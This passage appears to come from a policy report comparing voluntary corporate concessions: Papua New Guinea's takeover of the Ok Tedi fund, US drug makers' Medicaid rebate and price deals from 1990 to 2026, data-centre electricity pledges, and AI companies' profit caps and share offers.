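Peter O'Neill took over from Somare as prime minister in August 2011 and returned to office after the 2012 election. His government argued that a foreign company should no longer help govern the fund. BHP was also ready to leave, and in October 2012 the fund amended its constitution so that the three directors BHP used to appoint would choose their own successors. Garnaut stepped down as chairman, and Morauta, who had negotiated the original deal as prime minister, replaced him.

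The following March, O'Neill told the fund that the state wanted to buy its shares. According to Wylie, O'Neill also made approval of the mine's extension conditional on a sale. Morauta offered to give the shares to a government-controlled trust if the state paid compensation and left the fund independent, but the talks failed.

On 18 September 2013 parliament passed two laws. The first, the Mining (Ok Tedi Tenth Supplemental Agreement) Act 2013, cancelled the fund's shares and issued 122.2 million new ones to the state. It left the prime minister to decide, on the cabinet's advice, whether to pay any compensation. Papua New Guinea's constitution limits compulsory acquisition, but the Act relied on the fund not being a citizen. The founders had registered the fund in Singapore to protect it, but this made its shares easier to take.

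The second law amended the 2001 Act by repealing section 5, so the state could sue BHP again. The immunity, which had lasted about eleven and a half years, depended on an ordinary Act that a later majority could repeal. BHP had no way to take its shares back, and it had given up its seats on the board eleven months earlier. A firm that hands over the whole benefit at the start has little left to bargain with if the government changes its mind.

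The Tenth Supplemental Act also voided any agreement in which someone had given up the right to sue BHP. This helped villagers only against BHP. Releases they had given to the mining company, which the state now owned, stayed in force. Neither law mentioned the fund's promise to cover BHP's losses, so the cost of a successful claim against BHP might still have been paid from money meant for the province. Claimants would also have had to prove their case, often about decades-old damage.

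The state froze the fund's accounts in Papua New Guinea and tried to replace its managers. The fund dismissed 84 of its 91 direct employees and shelved $136 million of spending commitments. It also asked the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes to restore its shares, but the tribunal ruled in 2015 that it had no jurisdiction. A constitutional challenge in Papua New Guinea also failed.

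### Who controls the savings

The long-term fund was mostly invested abroad, beyond parliament's reach. In October 2013 the fund removed the right of the three Papua New Guinean bodies to appoint directors, and the dispute went to court in Singapore. The state argued that a partly oral agreement from 2001 gave it and BHP equal oversight, which the fund could not remove without the state's consent. It also argued that the fund held its assets on a charitable trust.

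The High Court dismissed the claims in April 2019, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision a year later. The appeal judges admitted that the state's case had "some intuitive attraction", since it seemed odd for a government to leave directors so free. But both sides had employed expensive lawyers and put everything else in writing. A Rothschild banker who had mediated the talks testified that the two sides had considered making the rules on appointing directors permanent but had decided to protect only the Program Rules.

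The judges decided that the Program Rules incorporated the fund's purposes, so the directors could not change those purposes on their own. The state therefore lost its influence over appointments but kept its veto over the rules and its rights to enforce them and to receive annual accounts. Loop PNG reported that Davis Steven, the justice minister, drew attention to the judges' sympathetic words.

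People claiming to represent the affected communities then sued for the whole fund, worth $1.48 billion, and also lost. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the fund owed them fiduciary duties, meaning a legal obligation to put their interests first, according to a summary by the fund's lawyers in the directory Legal 500. The communities the fund was set up to help therefore cannot go to court as beneficiaries to enforce its rules, though the state and BHP can.

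### What each party has now

The fund began new projects in 2017, using its investment income. It now works mainly in Western Province, where it flies nurses to remote villages and runs schools and farming projects. It spent $42 million on its programmes in 2023. The old formula would have reserved at most about $25 million of the $222 million dividend of 2012 for the province. The fund lost most of its income in the takeover, but the province may now receive more from it each year than the dividend rules guaranteed.

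Kroll's *Independent Review* (2026), which the fund commissioned, reported provisional income of $263.1 million and expenses of $57.5 million for 2025. Combined with earlier accounts, those figures suggest assets of about $2.1 billion. According to the fund's own draft figures, its health patrols reached more than 90,000 people that year. Kroll made no site visits and could not reliably assess what the projects had achieved.

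BHP lost its statutory protection, but it had already given up its stake in the mine in 2002. Parliament could reopen claims about BHP's own years there, but could not easily hold the company liable for waste that later owners put in the river. Leaving may therefore have been worth more to BHP than the immunity.

The state kept its tax revenue and then took the majority stake, so the government is responsible for regulating a polluter it owns. Villagers received compensation and some of the fund's services, but also lived with many more years of mine waste.

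In June 2026 Prime Minister James Marape announced that the mine, due to close in 2029, would run until 2085. He also promised Western Province a larger share, which would give it nearly half of the total returns from resource projects, according to NBC PNG's *PM Marape announces major benefit boost and 56-year extension* (2026). The Program Rules still bar the fund from spending its capital on development before the mine closes. If the extension goes ahead, that capital could remain unavailable for development for almost sixty more years, unless both the state and BHP agree to change the rule.

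## Drug makers' rebates and price deals in the United States

Drug makers sell to the American government every year, so the two sides have bargained repeatedly, whereas BHP gave up its shares all at once. The price pledges of 1993 came between two larger offers, by Merck in 1990 and by the whole industry in 2009. Individual companies began making a third set of offers in September 2025.

### Merck's offer to Medicaid

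In the late 1980s Medicaid paid more for medicines than other large buyers. It reimbursed pharmacies and hospitals one by one, while the Veterans Affairs Department (VA) and health maintenance organisations (HMOs, insurers that manage their members' care) used their size to negotiate discounts. Medicaid's bill for outpatient drugs rose from $2.0 billion in 1984 to $4.6 billion in 1990, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper *How the Medicaid Rebate on Prescription Drugs Affects Pricing* (Cook and Harrison, 1996). Some states had begun to ask drug companies for competitive bids, and Senator David Pryor of Arkansas was preparing a bill to extend bidding nationwide.

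In April 1990 Merck offered every state its "best price", the lowest it gave any large customer, on drugs that only Merck sold. In return, the state had to cover all of those drugs. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet called this "a preemptive discount plan". A Merck spokesman conceded that the offer was partly a response to Pryor's bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leading Drug Firm to Cut Price on Products Sold to Medicaid*.

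The offer was cheap for Merck. Medicaid accounted for 8% to 10% of its roughly $3 billion in American sales, and its discounts to big customers were only 7% to 12%, so giving Medicaid the same discounts would cost $17 million to $36 million a year. Merck could also expect new sales, since about a dozen states excluded or restricted its main patented drugs. Five states, including California, still did not cover its cholesterol drug Mevacor more than 30 months after its approval.

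Other companies gave some buyers much larger discounts. According to Pryor, Glaxo sold its ulcer drug Zantac to the VA at about 67% below the retail price. A rule that gave Medicaid every company's best price would therefore cost Glaxo far more than Merck. The industry's trade association voted against Merck's plan in May, although four companies, including Glaxo, supported it (Pink Sheet's *Merck Has Four Companies Behind "Equal Access" Medicaid Proposal*). California accepted the offer in June. By August, Pfizer, Glaxo and Upjohn had produced their own plans.

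Pryor told other senators that Congress should consider only plans that gave Medicaid the lowest price any buyer paid, which ruled out the Glaxo and Upjohn plans. But he also wrote that companies set their own best prices, so they "could easily eliminate the 'best price' over time" (Pink Sheet).

That autumn Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to pay a rebate. A company that refused to pay lost federal Medicaid money for its drugs, and states had to cover the drugs of every company that took part. Merck told its shareholders that the law "largely reflects the Company's approach". Merck had avoided national bidding and won the open access it wanted, and its competitors now had to make the same concession at a higher cost.

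### How the best-price rule discourages discounts

Under the 1990 law, the rebate on a brand-name drug is the larger of two amounts. One is a percentage, initially 12.5% and 15.1% by the mid-1990s, of the average price that wholesalers pay for the drug when it is sold through retail pharmacies. The other is the difference between that average and the lowest price given to any other buyer. If a company raises a drug's price faster than inflation, it also owes Medicaid the excess.

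Suppose a drug has an average price of $100 a pack and costs $10 to make, and Medicaid buys 250 packs a month. An HMO will buy 100 packs, but only at $60. Without the best-price rule, the company would accept and make a $5,000 profit. Under the rule, the sale raises Medicaid's rebate from $15.10 to $40 a pack, which costs the company $6,225, so it refuses. The rule raises the company's break-even price for the HMO sale from $10 to $63.50. If Medicaid bought only 100 packs, the extra rebate would cost $2,490 and the company would still make the sale.

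Companies cut their best-price discounts, as Pryor had feared. Cook and Harrison found that the average discount fell from more than 36% in 1991 to 19% in 1994. Had discounts stayed at their 1991 level, the basic rebate would have averaged 38.6% in 1994 instead of 22.8%. Medicaid still collected $1.8 billion in rebates that year on drug purchases of $9.5 billion. The CBO had expected some decline when it first estimated the savings.

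The VA suffered most at first because its long-term contract expired just as the law took effect. Many of its prices rose by 60% to 80%, and a few by more than 1,000%, a congressional lawyer said in December 1991 (Pink Sheet). Congress later exempted the VA's prices from the rule. By then Glaxo was campaigning to replace the best-price rule with a flat percentage, and Merck was lobbying to keep it. Merck was also preparing to bid for private customers, apparently expecting few competitors to risk a large discount now.

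The effect on ordinary prices is harder to measure. *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (Scott Morton, 1997) compared heart drug prices before and after the rules took effect in January 1991. Prices rose about 4% on average for brands that faced generic competitors but did not change significantly for patented brands. Generic makers also raised prices more in markets with few competitors, perhaps because brands had become less willing to undercut them. The data left out HMOs, which had some of the largest discounts to lose, so the true effect was probably larger.

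Duggan and Scott Morton (2006), in *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement*, studied the part of the formula that sets Medicaid's payment at a fixed fraction of a drug's average price. Under this rule, a company that charges private buyers more also collects more from Medicaid, whose patients pay almost nothing and so have little reason to buy less. The incentive to raise prices is weak for a drug like Lipitor, which got less than 6% of its 2002 revenue from Medicaid, but strong for the antipsychotic Zyprexa, which got nearly 75%.

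Among the 200 best-selling drugs, a Medicaid share 10 percentage points higher was associated with prices 7% higher in 1997 and 10% higher in 2002. Duggan and Scott Morton calculated that other patients' prescriptions would have cost 13.3% less in 2002 without the rule. This estimate would be too high if drugs for illnesses common among Medicaid patients are expensive for other reasons, as they might be. But generics, whose makers have little power over prices, showed no such pattern, which supports the explanation that the rule raised prices.

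The two studies appear to disagree about patented drugs. One likely reason is that the inflation penalty limits price increases on existing drugs but not the launch prices of new ones. Many of the best-selling drugs in 2002 had launched after the rebate law took effect. Duggan and Scott Morton also found that companies with large Medicaid sales introduced more new versions of their drugs, and each new strength or form starts with a new base price.

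### The $80 billion promise of 2009

When President Obama took office, his advisers believed that industry opposition had helped defeat Clinton's health reform. In June 2009 the drug makers' association, by then called the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), promised about $80 billion over ten years towards a new attempt at reform. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published many of the emails behind the agreement in 2012. *The 80 Billion Dollar Sellout* (Mayer, 2012) reprints their staff's memo.

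White House officials had first asked for more than $100 billion. At a meeting on 10 June they described two measures that the industry dreaded. One was a 15% rebate on all drugs bought through Part D, Medicare's prescription benefit, which they thought would raise $90 billion over ten years. The other would end the tax deduction for advertising to consumers, which would raise another $10 billion. That evening PhRMA's chief lobbyist, Bryant Hall, wrote that Obama would endorse the rebate in his Saturday radio address unless the two sides made a deal. Hall did not think the Senate would pass the rebate, and wrote that it "isn't even a real threat."

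A week later PhRMA agreed to pay anyway, and its own summary of the agreement helps to explain why. According to the summary, the White House and Senator Max Baucus, who chaired the Finance Committee, had agreed that the final law would contain no price controls in Part D and no government-run drug plan. It would also keep the 2003 "non-interference" clause, which barred Medicare from price negotiations between drug companies and the private insurers that run Part D plans. Separately, White House officials had promised to oppose imports of cheaper foreign drugs. Nancy-Ann DeParle, who led the reform effort, told Hall that they had decided this "based on how constructive you guys have been".

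The promise also cost the industry less than $80 billion. Part of the money would come from a 50% discount on brand-name drugs in Part D's "doughnut hole", a gap in coverage in which patients paid the full price. Suppose 100 patients need a drug that sells for $100 and costs $5 to make, and half of them stop taking it when they reach the gap. The company earns $4,750 from the rest. If it halves the price and 90 patients stay, it earns $4,050. It can report discounts worth $4,500 while losing $700. The reform would also give insurance to millions of people, who might then buy more medicines.

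PhRMA also traded its political support. It spent nearly $70 million on two groups that advertised in favour of the law, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Emails Show White House Helped Create Third-Party Advertising Initiative* (2012). A senior Democratic official told the New York Times that the bill could not have passed either chamber over PhRMA's opposition (Baker, 2012, *Lobby E-Mails Show Depth of Obama Ties to Drug Industry*). Unlike the firms in the economists' models, the drug makers could threaten to defeat a law that the government wanted, which gave the government reason to make concessions in return for their cooperation.

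The two sides had not signed a written version of the agreement. In August 2009 PhRMA's president, Billy Tauzin, said it ruled out Medicare price negotiation, while the White House said the subject had not explicitly come up (Los Angeles Times' *White House deal with drug firms draws flak*). After a House bill included negotiation, White House officials assured the companies that the deal stood, according to KFF Health News' *Obama To Drug Industry*. PhRMA wrote the summary that contains the explicit promise, so it is better evidence of how the industry understood the deal than of how the White House did. The committee's Democrats called the Republican investigation one-sided.

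By the time Obama signed the law in March 2010, House Democrats had added costs that by one estimate raised the industry's contribution above $100 billion. But the industry got the exclusions it cared about most. The final bill dropped the House provision on Medicare negotiation, and the Senate had voted down drug imports (White House file in the Obama Presidential Library's *HECC Health Reform*, 2026). Senator Max Baucus had reversed his position to help the industry. In 2007 he had opened a committee session on allowing Medicare to negotiate drug prices by quoting President Kennedy, "Let us never fear to negotiate" (Baucus (2007), in *Markup Statement of Senator Max Baucus (D-Mont.) Regarding Medicare Drug Price Negotiation*).

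### Medicare negotiates after all

The non-interference clause remained unchanged until August 2022, thirteen years after PhRMA's deal. The deal mattered most in 2010, when Democrats had large majorities in both chambers. Republicans controlled the House for the next eight years and would probably have blocked price negotiation even if there had been no deal. In 2019 a Democratic House passed a negotiation bill, but the Senate did not take it up.

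The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed with no Republican votes, under a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority. It requires Medicare to negotiate prices for a growing number of brand-name drugs that have been sold for years without a generic competitor. A company that refuses must pay a heavy tax on its sales of the drug or withdraw all its products from Medicare and Medicaid. The penalty is essential, since the Congressional Budget Office had advised in 2007 that lifting the ban on Medicare negotiation would save almost nothing by itself.

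Medicare's first ten negotiated drug prices took effect on 1 January 2026. Its administrators estimated that these prices would have cut 2023 spending on those drugs by 22%, or $6 billion. Prices for 15 more drugs take effect in 2027, and by the administrators' estimate would have cut 2024 spending on them by 44%, or $12 billion. Both estimates account for the rebates that Medicare's insurers were already getting, but they come from the agency that negotiated the prices.

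At $6 billion a year, thirteen years of delay was worth roughly $78 billion, about what the industry promised in 2009. That estimate may be too high because Medicare spent less on drugs in the early years, or too low because a programme that began in 2010 would have covered many more than ten drugs by 2022. The 2022 law also replaced the doughnut-hole discount with one that companies owe on most brand-name sales in Part D, so the industry's original concession became a larger obligation.

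### The foreign-price deals of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 President Trump wrote to 17 large drug makers demanding that they charge Americans no more than the lowest price in other rich countries, which his administration calls "most favored nation" pricing. In late September he announced a 100% tariff on imported brand-name drugs. Pfizer signed an agreement within days, and AstraZeneca, EMD Serono, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk followed that autumn. Nine more companies joined on 19 December. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Largest Developments to Date in Bringing Most-Favored-Nation* (2025) lists them as Amgen, Bristol Myers Squibb, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Gilead, GSK, Merck, Novartis and Sanofi. Johnson & Johnson and AbbVie signed in January, and Regeneron, the last of the 17, signed later in the spring. The administration announced deals with another nine manufacturers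 on 31 August 2026.

The companies agreed to give state Medicaid programmes prices matched to those abroad on existing drugs and to launch new drugs at prices no higher than in comparable countries. They also agreed to sell some medicines directly to patients through a government website, TrumpRx, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Touts Drug Price Wins Even as Plans for Savings Unclear* (2025). Lilly and Novo Nordisk also capped the monthly Medicare price of their diabetes and obesity drugs at $245, below the $274 that Medicare negotiated for Novo Nordisk's drug under the 2022 law. The nine companies that signed in December got three years' relief from the tariffs in return and together pledged $150 billion of investment, according to the news site MEAWW's *Trump secures new 'Most Favored Nation' deals with 9 global pharmaceutical companies*.

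The contracts are secret, including the method for calculating the new prices. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued in January 2026 to obtain the Pfizer and Lilly texts (Axios' *Trump administration pressed on details of drug price deals* (2026)). Outsiders can check the prices advertised on TrumpRx, but without the contracts they can't check what a state pays or what it would have paid with no deal.

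The remaining estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. The White House's economists reportedly put the savings at $529 billion over ten years. *Promises Made, Promises Broken* (2026), a Senate HELP Committee report by Bernie Sanders's Democratic staff, said that prices were still soaring. In the trade press, Buntz's *Drug companies sign "Most Favored Nation" deals, then raise prices anyway* (2026) reported increases within weeks of the December signings. Higher list prices do not prove that a company broke its agreement, because the published terms do not cover most sales to private insurers. AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, pointed out that employers, taxpayers and patients would go on paying those costs through premiums.

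Medicaid is also where drug makers can most easily promise a price cut. Merck's offer and the law that followed had already given the program some of the lowest prices in the country, and the 2010 reform raised the minimum rebate to 23.1%. Matching foreign prices may therefore save less than it seems, and most of the savings would go to government budgets, since Medicaid patients pay little for their prescriptions.

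The promise on new drugs has the weakness that Pryor noticed in 1990. If the American price cannot exceed the lowest price abroad, a company can comply by charging more abroad or by delaying sales in countries that insist on a discount. Because the American market is so large, a company might find it worthwhile to give up a small foreign one, just as the company in the earlier example refused the HMO.

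Investors saw the deals as protection. Analysts at the bank Leerink thought they showed that Trump "is unlikely to attack the industry in 2026" (BioSpace's *Trump Administration Reaches Pricing Agreements With 9 More Drugmakers*). Yet at about the same time, Medicare's administrators proposed tying some of its payments to foreign prices. The White House's *Savings from Most-Favored-Nation Drug Pricing Policy* (2026) also described work with Congress to make the voluntary agreements permanent by law, and officials were still pressing for a bill in September, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026).

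Merck's offer became law within seven months because Pryor already had a bill and a compulsory version suited Merck. PhRMA kept price negotiation out of a law that the White House badly wanted to pass. The companies that signed in 2025 dealt with a president who could impose and lift the tariff himself, much like the politicians in McChesney's theory who threaten a rule to extract a payment. He cannot bind his successor, and three years of tariff relief from December 2025 will end just before his term does.

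The companies may not all want the same thing from Congress. A statute would force competitors that have not signed to match the signers' terms, which was the advantage Merck gained in 1990. It would also prevent companies from abandoning their foreign-matched prices once the tariff threat has passed, which the signers may have been counting on doing.

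## Data-centre pledges on electricity bills and local benefits

Data centres are warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. Companies that build them need permission from the city or county where each one stands, whereas drug makers bargain over prices mainly with one national government. In 2026 hundreds of local governments stopped giving that permission. The companies promised to pay for their own electricity, and in March seven of them signed a joint pledge at the White House.

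### Rising bills and local bans

American electricity prices rose 7.1% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Several reports pointed to large data centres as the main cause, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attributed the recent increases to inflation, supply shortages and overdue grid repairs, but acknowledged the growing effect of AI, according to Latitude Media. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm ICF that rising demand could add 15% to 40% to monthly bills by 2030.

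Residents also object to noise, water use and emissions. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026).

Counts of local moratoriums, or temporary bans, on data centres vary with the method. In August an incomplete National League of Cities list included 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, three of which had made theirs permanent (Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026)). By October nearly 500 had passed one, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

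In the economists' three-stage game, an offer is least likely to work when campaigning takes few resources. Residents need far fewer resources to pressure a council than to pressure Congress, and a council can pass a moratorium in one evening. Companies would have to lobby hundreds of councils, a difficulty that E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* describes.

State and federal bans made less progress. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Three weeks after the White House signing, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June (WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*).

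### What the companies promised

In January President Trump wrote that technology companies must "pay their own way". On 13 January Microsoft published five commitments to the communities around its data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) described them as an attempt to head off customers' anger. Microsoft was fairly open about this motive. Its *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay more for electricity because of AI.

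Microsoft promised to ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. It also promised to put more water back into each district than it takes out, and not to ask towns to cut its property taxes. These promises apply to data centres that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not to capacity it rents from others. The tax promise does not cover state taxes, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

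A week later OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at Stargate, its network of large data centres. According to OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), the method would vary by site, from building dedicated power plants to paying for new lines. Anthropic followed on 11 February, while the White House was discussing a similar pledge with large technology companies (Plautz, 2026, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*). Anthropic said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and would cover increases in market prices caused by its demand until new power plants could meet that demand. For existing data centres where it rents space, it said only that it was "exploring" what to do.

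Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a joint pledge on 4 March, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits them to pay for new power and lines "whether they use the electricity or not".

| Promise | New power | Grid upgrades | Water | Local taxes | Jobs |
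|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Contracts in advance for the power it will use | Pays for lines and substations | Returns more than it withdraws | Seeks no property-tax cuts | Trains local workers with unions and colleges |
| OpenAI | Pays, by a method that varies by site | Pays, by a method that varies by site | Low-water cooling | None | Training academies |
| Anthropic | Works to add supply and covers price effects until then | Pays 100% of connection upgrades | Water-efficient cooling | None | Forecasts jobs but sets no hiring terms |
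| White House pledge | Builds, brings or buys new supply | Pays for all upgrades | None | None | Local hiring and training |

None of these promises gives a household, a city or a regulator a right to sue. Trump's proclamation *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) declared the commitments national policy but set no penalty and named no agency to enforce them. The companies agreed only to "voluntarily negotiate" rates with utilities and states. Trump had called the pledge "PR help", and the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* described it as self-commitment in place of new statutory mandates.

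### How a data centre's costs reach household bills

Under cost-of-service regulation, a utility's customers cover its costs together, so whatever one customer does not pay, the others usually do.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines for a data centre that reserves 1,000 megawatts but uses only 600. If the lines last 40 years, the utility has to collect $105 million in the first year, with $25 million covering depreciation and $80 million providing an 8% return on the $1 billion. Its million other customers together use 9,400 megawatts.

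| How the commission divides the cost | Data centre pays | Others pay | Average per other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost by use | $6.3 million | $98.7 million | $98.70 |
| The data centre pays only for the share of the lines it uses | $63 million | $42 million | $42 |
| It pays for at least 85% of what it reserved | $89.3 million | $15.8 million | $15.80 |
| It pays for everything it reserved | $105 million | $0 | $0 |

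The utility's shareholders may absorb the gap at first, but the utility can ask the commission to move the cost to other customers the next time rates are set. Customers in seven states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, are already covering $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy.

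Data centres also raise bills by competing for power. If the other customers buy 50 million megawatt-hours a year and new demand raises the price by $2 per megawatt-hour, they pay another $100 million a year, even if the data centre has paid for every line. Of the four promises, only Anthropic's includes covering this cost directly. That requires estimating what the price would have been without its data centres, the same problem that makes drug companies' price promises hard to check. The White House pledge instead relies on new power plants to keep prices down, and these can take years to build.

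A large customer can also lower other people's bills. If a data centre pays $50 million a year towards older lines with spare capacity, the commission can cut other customers' bills by an average of $50. OpenAI expects its Michigan site to share the grid's fixed costs in this way.

### Ohio's binding tariff

In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area. A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and terms, and the commission's approval makes it binding. Under this one, new data centres larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need each month, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years for a site to build up to full use. Companies must also show that they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

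The White House pledge is stricter on paper, at 100% against the tariff's 85%. But the tariff applies to every new data centre of that size, including those whose owners have made no pledge, and the utility can collect the money as an ordinary bill. The tariff also discourages speculative requests. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, and the utilities may then build for demand that never arrives. After the tariff took effect, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

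The tariff still leaves other customers at risk. In the example, the utility has written off only $300 million of its lines after 12 years. If the data centre then closes and nobody else needs the lines, other customers could owe the remaining $700 million.

The pledges came after such tariffs and borrowed their main idea. When nearly 200 more utilities, developers and governors joined the White House pledge in July, the chief executive of PPL, a utility group that signed, noted that his companies already had "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs" (White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026)). In Wisconsin, Microsoft supported a special rate for "Very Large Customers", and OpenAI's partners planned to pay for all their power infrastructure through a dedicated rate. Both plans were already under way when the companies made their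 January promises. Still, a company that has publicly promised such terms will find it awkward to argue against them before a commission.

### Two cities and a township

St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in benefits from the developer of a proposed data centre. According to Route Fifty, the money supports internet access and digital skills, environmental justice programmes and transport improvements. The developer also accepted targets for hiring, wages, job creation and transparency. The city signed the agreement and can enforce it, unlike a corporate pledge. The projects in Data Center Watch's count cost about $1.7 billion on average, so $15 million would be less than 1% of that. Such agreements often also fix a project's planning rules, which gives the developer some of the security that a mining company gets from a no-objection clause.

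In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted against rezoning land for what is now a Stargate site. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks. It received about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund, along with limits on noise and water use. A court can enforce these terms, but the township accepted them under pressure from a lawsuit it could not easily afford.

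The developer of Project Blue, a data centre proposed near Tucson, Arizona, offered to build a pipeline to cool the site with treated wastewater, and to replace any drinking water the site used before the pipeline was finished. Residents of the desert city packed the public meetings to object, and in August 2025 the council voted 7–0 against annexing the site. The developer then pursued the project on county land outside the city, with a cooling system that needs much less water.

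### The record by December 2026

The pledges did not end demand for a federal rule, but Congress has not passed one. The Ratepayer Protection Act cleared a House committee 52–0 (E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill*) and the full House 417–3 (Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026)). Under the bill's standard, data centres of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full cost of the upgrades they require, but states would only have to begin considering the standard within a year and could then reject it.

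On 30 September the Senate voted 57–43 to advance the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. McCain's tobacco bill also received 57 votes in 1998. As with tobacco, opponents treated the industry's offer as a minimum. Only four Democrats supported the bill (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*). Senator Dick Durbin agreed that data centres should pay for grid upgrades but said the bill "does nothing to establish this requirement". Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had already called it "not nearly enough" and urged a national moratorium (E&E News, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*).

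States did more. In May Oklahoma enacted a law to protect households and small businesses from costs linked to large electricity users, while a Colorado bill failed (OK Energy Today, *Colorado fails in data center bill*, 2026). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the federal bill would "largely reinforce" the states' existing shift towards special tariffs (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). It is therefore hard to show that the pledges led to the new rules or delayed any.

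Local opposition kept growing. By 4 November voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and chosen tighter controls in 46, according to Ballotpedia figures in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Idaho's governor had joined the White House pledge in July, but Boise banned new "mega data centers" in November, when it had no applications for one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 despite the new state law. Memphis, where xAI built its Colossus data centres, adopted a 135-day pause in October.

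These cities also worried about noise, land and emissions, which the White House pledge does not cover. Nobody can say how many more cities would have acted without the pledges.

Supporters of the pledges can argue that many data centres already cover their electricity costs. A study commissioned by Amazon found that the company's existing data centres cover theirs in full, according to Power Magazine. A national pledge can also reach places where regulators have not yet written a tariff. Microsoft is paying for more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements near its data centre in Leesburg, Virginia. It also credits data centres with helping Quincy, Washington, where the poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, though other things changed in Quincy during those years and the figures come from the company.

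Better information may be more useful than the money companies offer. Brookings (2026) argues that a moratorium helps only if officials use the time to gather data and work with residents and companies. Microsoft has promised to publish the water use of each of its American data-centre regions, which would give councils figures they often lack.

The bans have so far delayed few projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects in areas with moratoriums and found that only about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts were likely to face delays, excluding the effect of a pause by Texas's environmental regulator. It expects 38 gigawatts to open in the US in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, most moratoriums don't cover a project's site, permit or timeline. Projects that still need permits are at greater risk because their developers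 must seek approval from councils that have seen voters reject data centres.

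## AI companies' offers of shares to the public

In the year that AI companies promised to pay for their own electricity, two of them proposed to give away shares. OpenAI discussed donating 5% of its stock for the benefit of the American public, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would put 5% of its stock into a fund of its own. The first plans of this kind date from 2019 and 2020, and they would have cost an AI company almost nothing unless the technology became extraordinarily profitable.

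### Profit caps and windfalls, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, and it capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a company would promise, years in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits it earned. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company earning $100 billion would pay nothing, one earning $1 trillion would pay $9 billion, and one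 earning $2 trillion would pay $209 billion.

O'Keefe's team thought companies might sign the Windfall Clause because the payments were unlikely and far off, while goodwill from governments and employees would come at once, but no leading AI company signed. The clause would also have been hard to enforce, since a company that owed $209 billion a year could afford to fight the contract in court for a long time.

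OpenAI abandoned its cap on investors' profits in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

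Whether the charity gained depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the investors' caps add up to $1 trillion. If total payouts reach $3 trillion, the charity would have received $2 trillion under the cap, while a 26% stake gives it $780 billion. If payouts reach $800 billion, it would have received nothing under the cap, while the stake gives it $208 billion. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the charity does better with the stake unless total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

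The foundation's stake remains the largest block of AI shares set aside for public purposes, and it was not entirely voluntary. State law protects a charity's assets, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop the conversion. They negotiated conditions before letting it go ahead.

### OpenAI's paper and the Sanders bill

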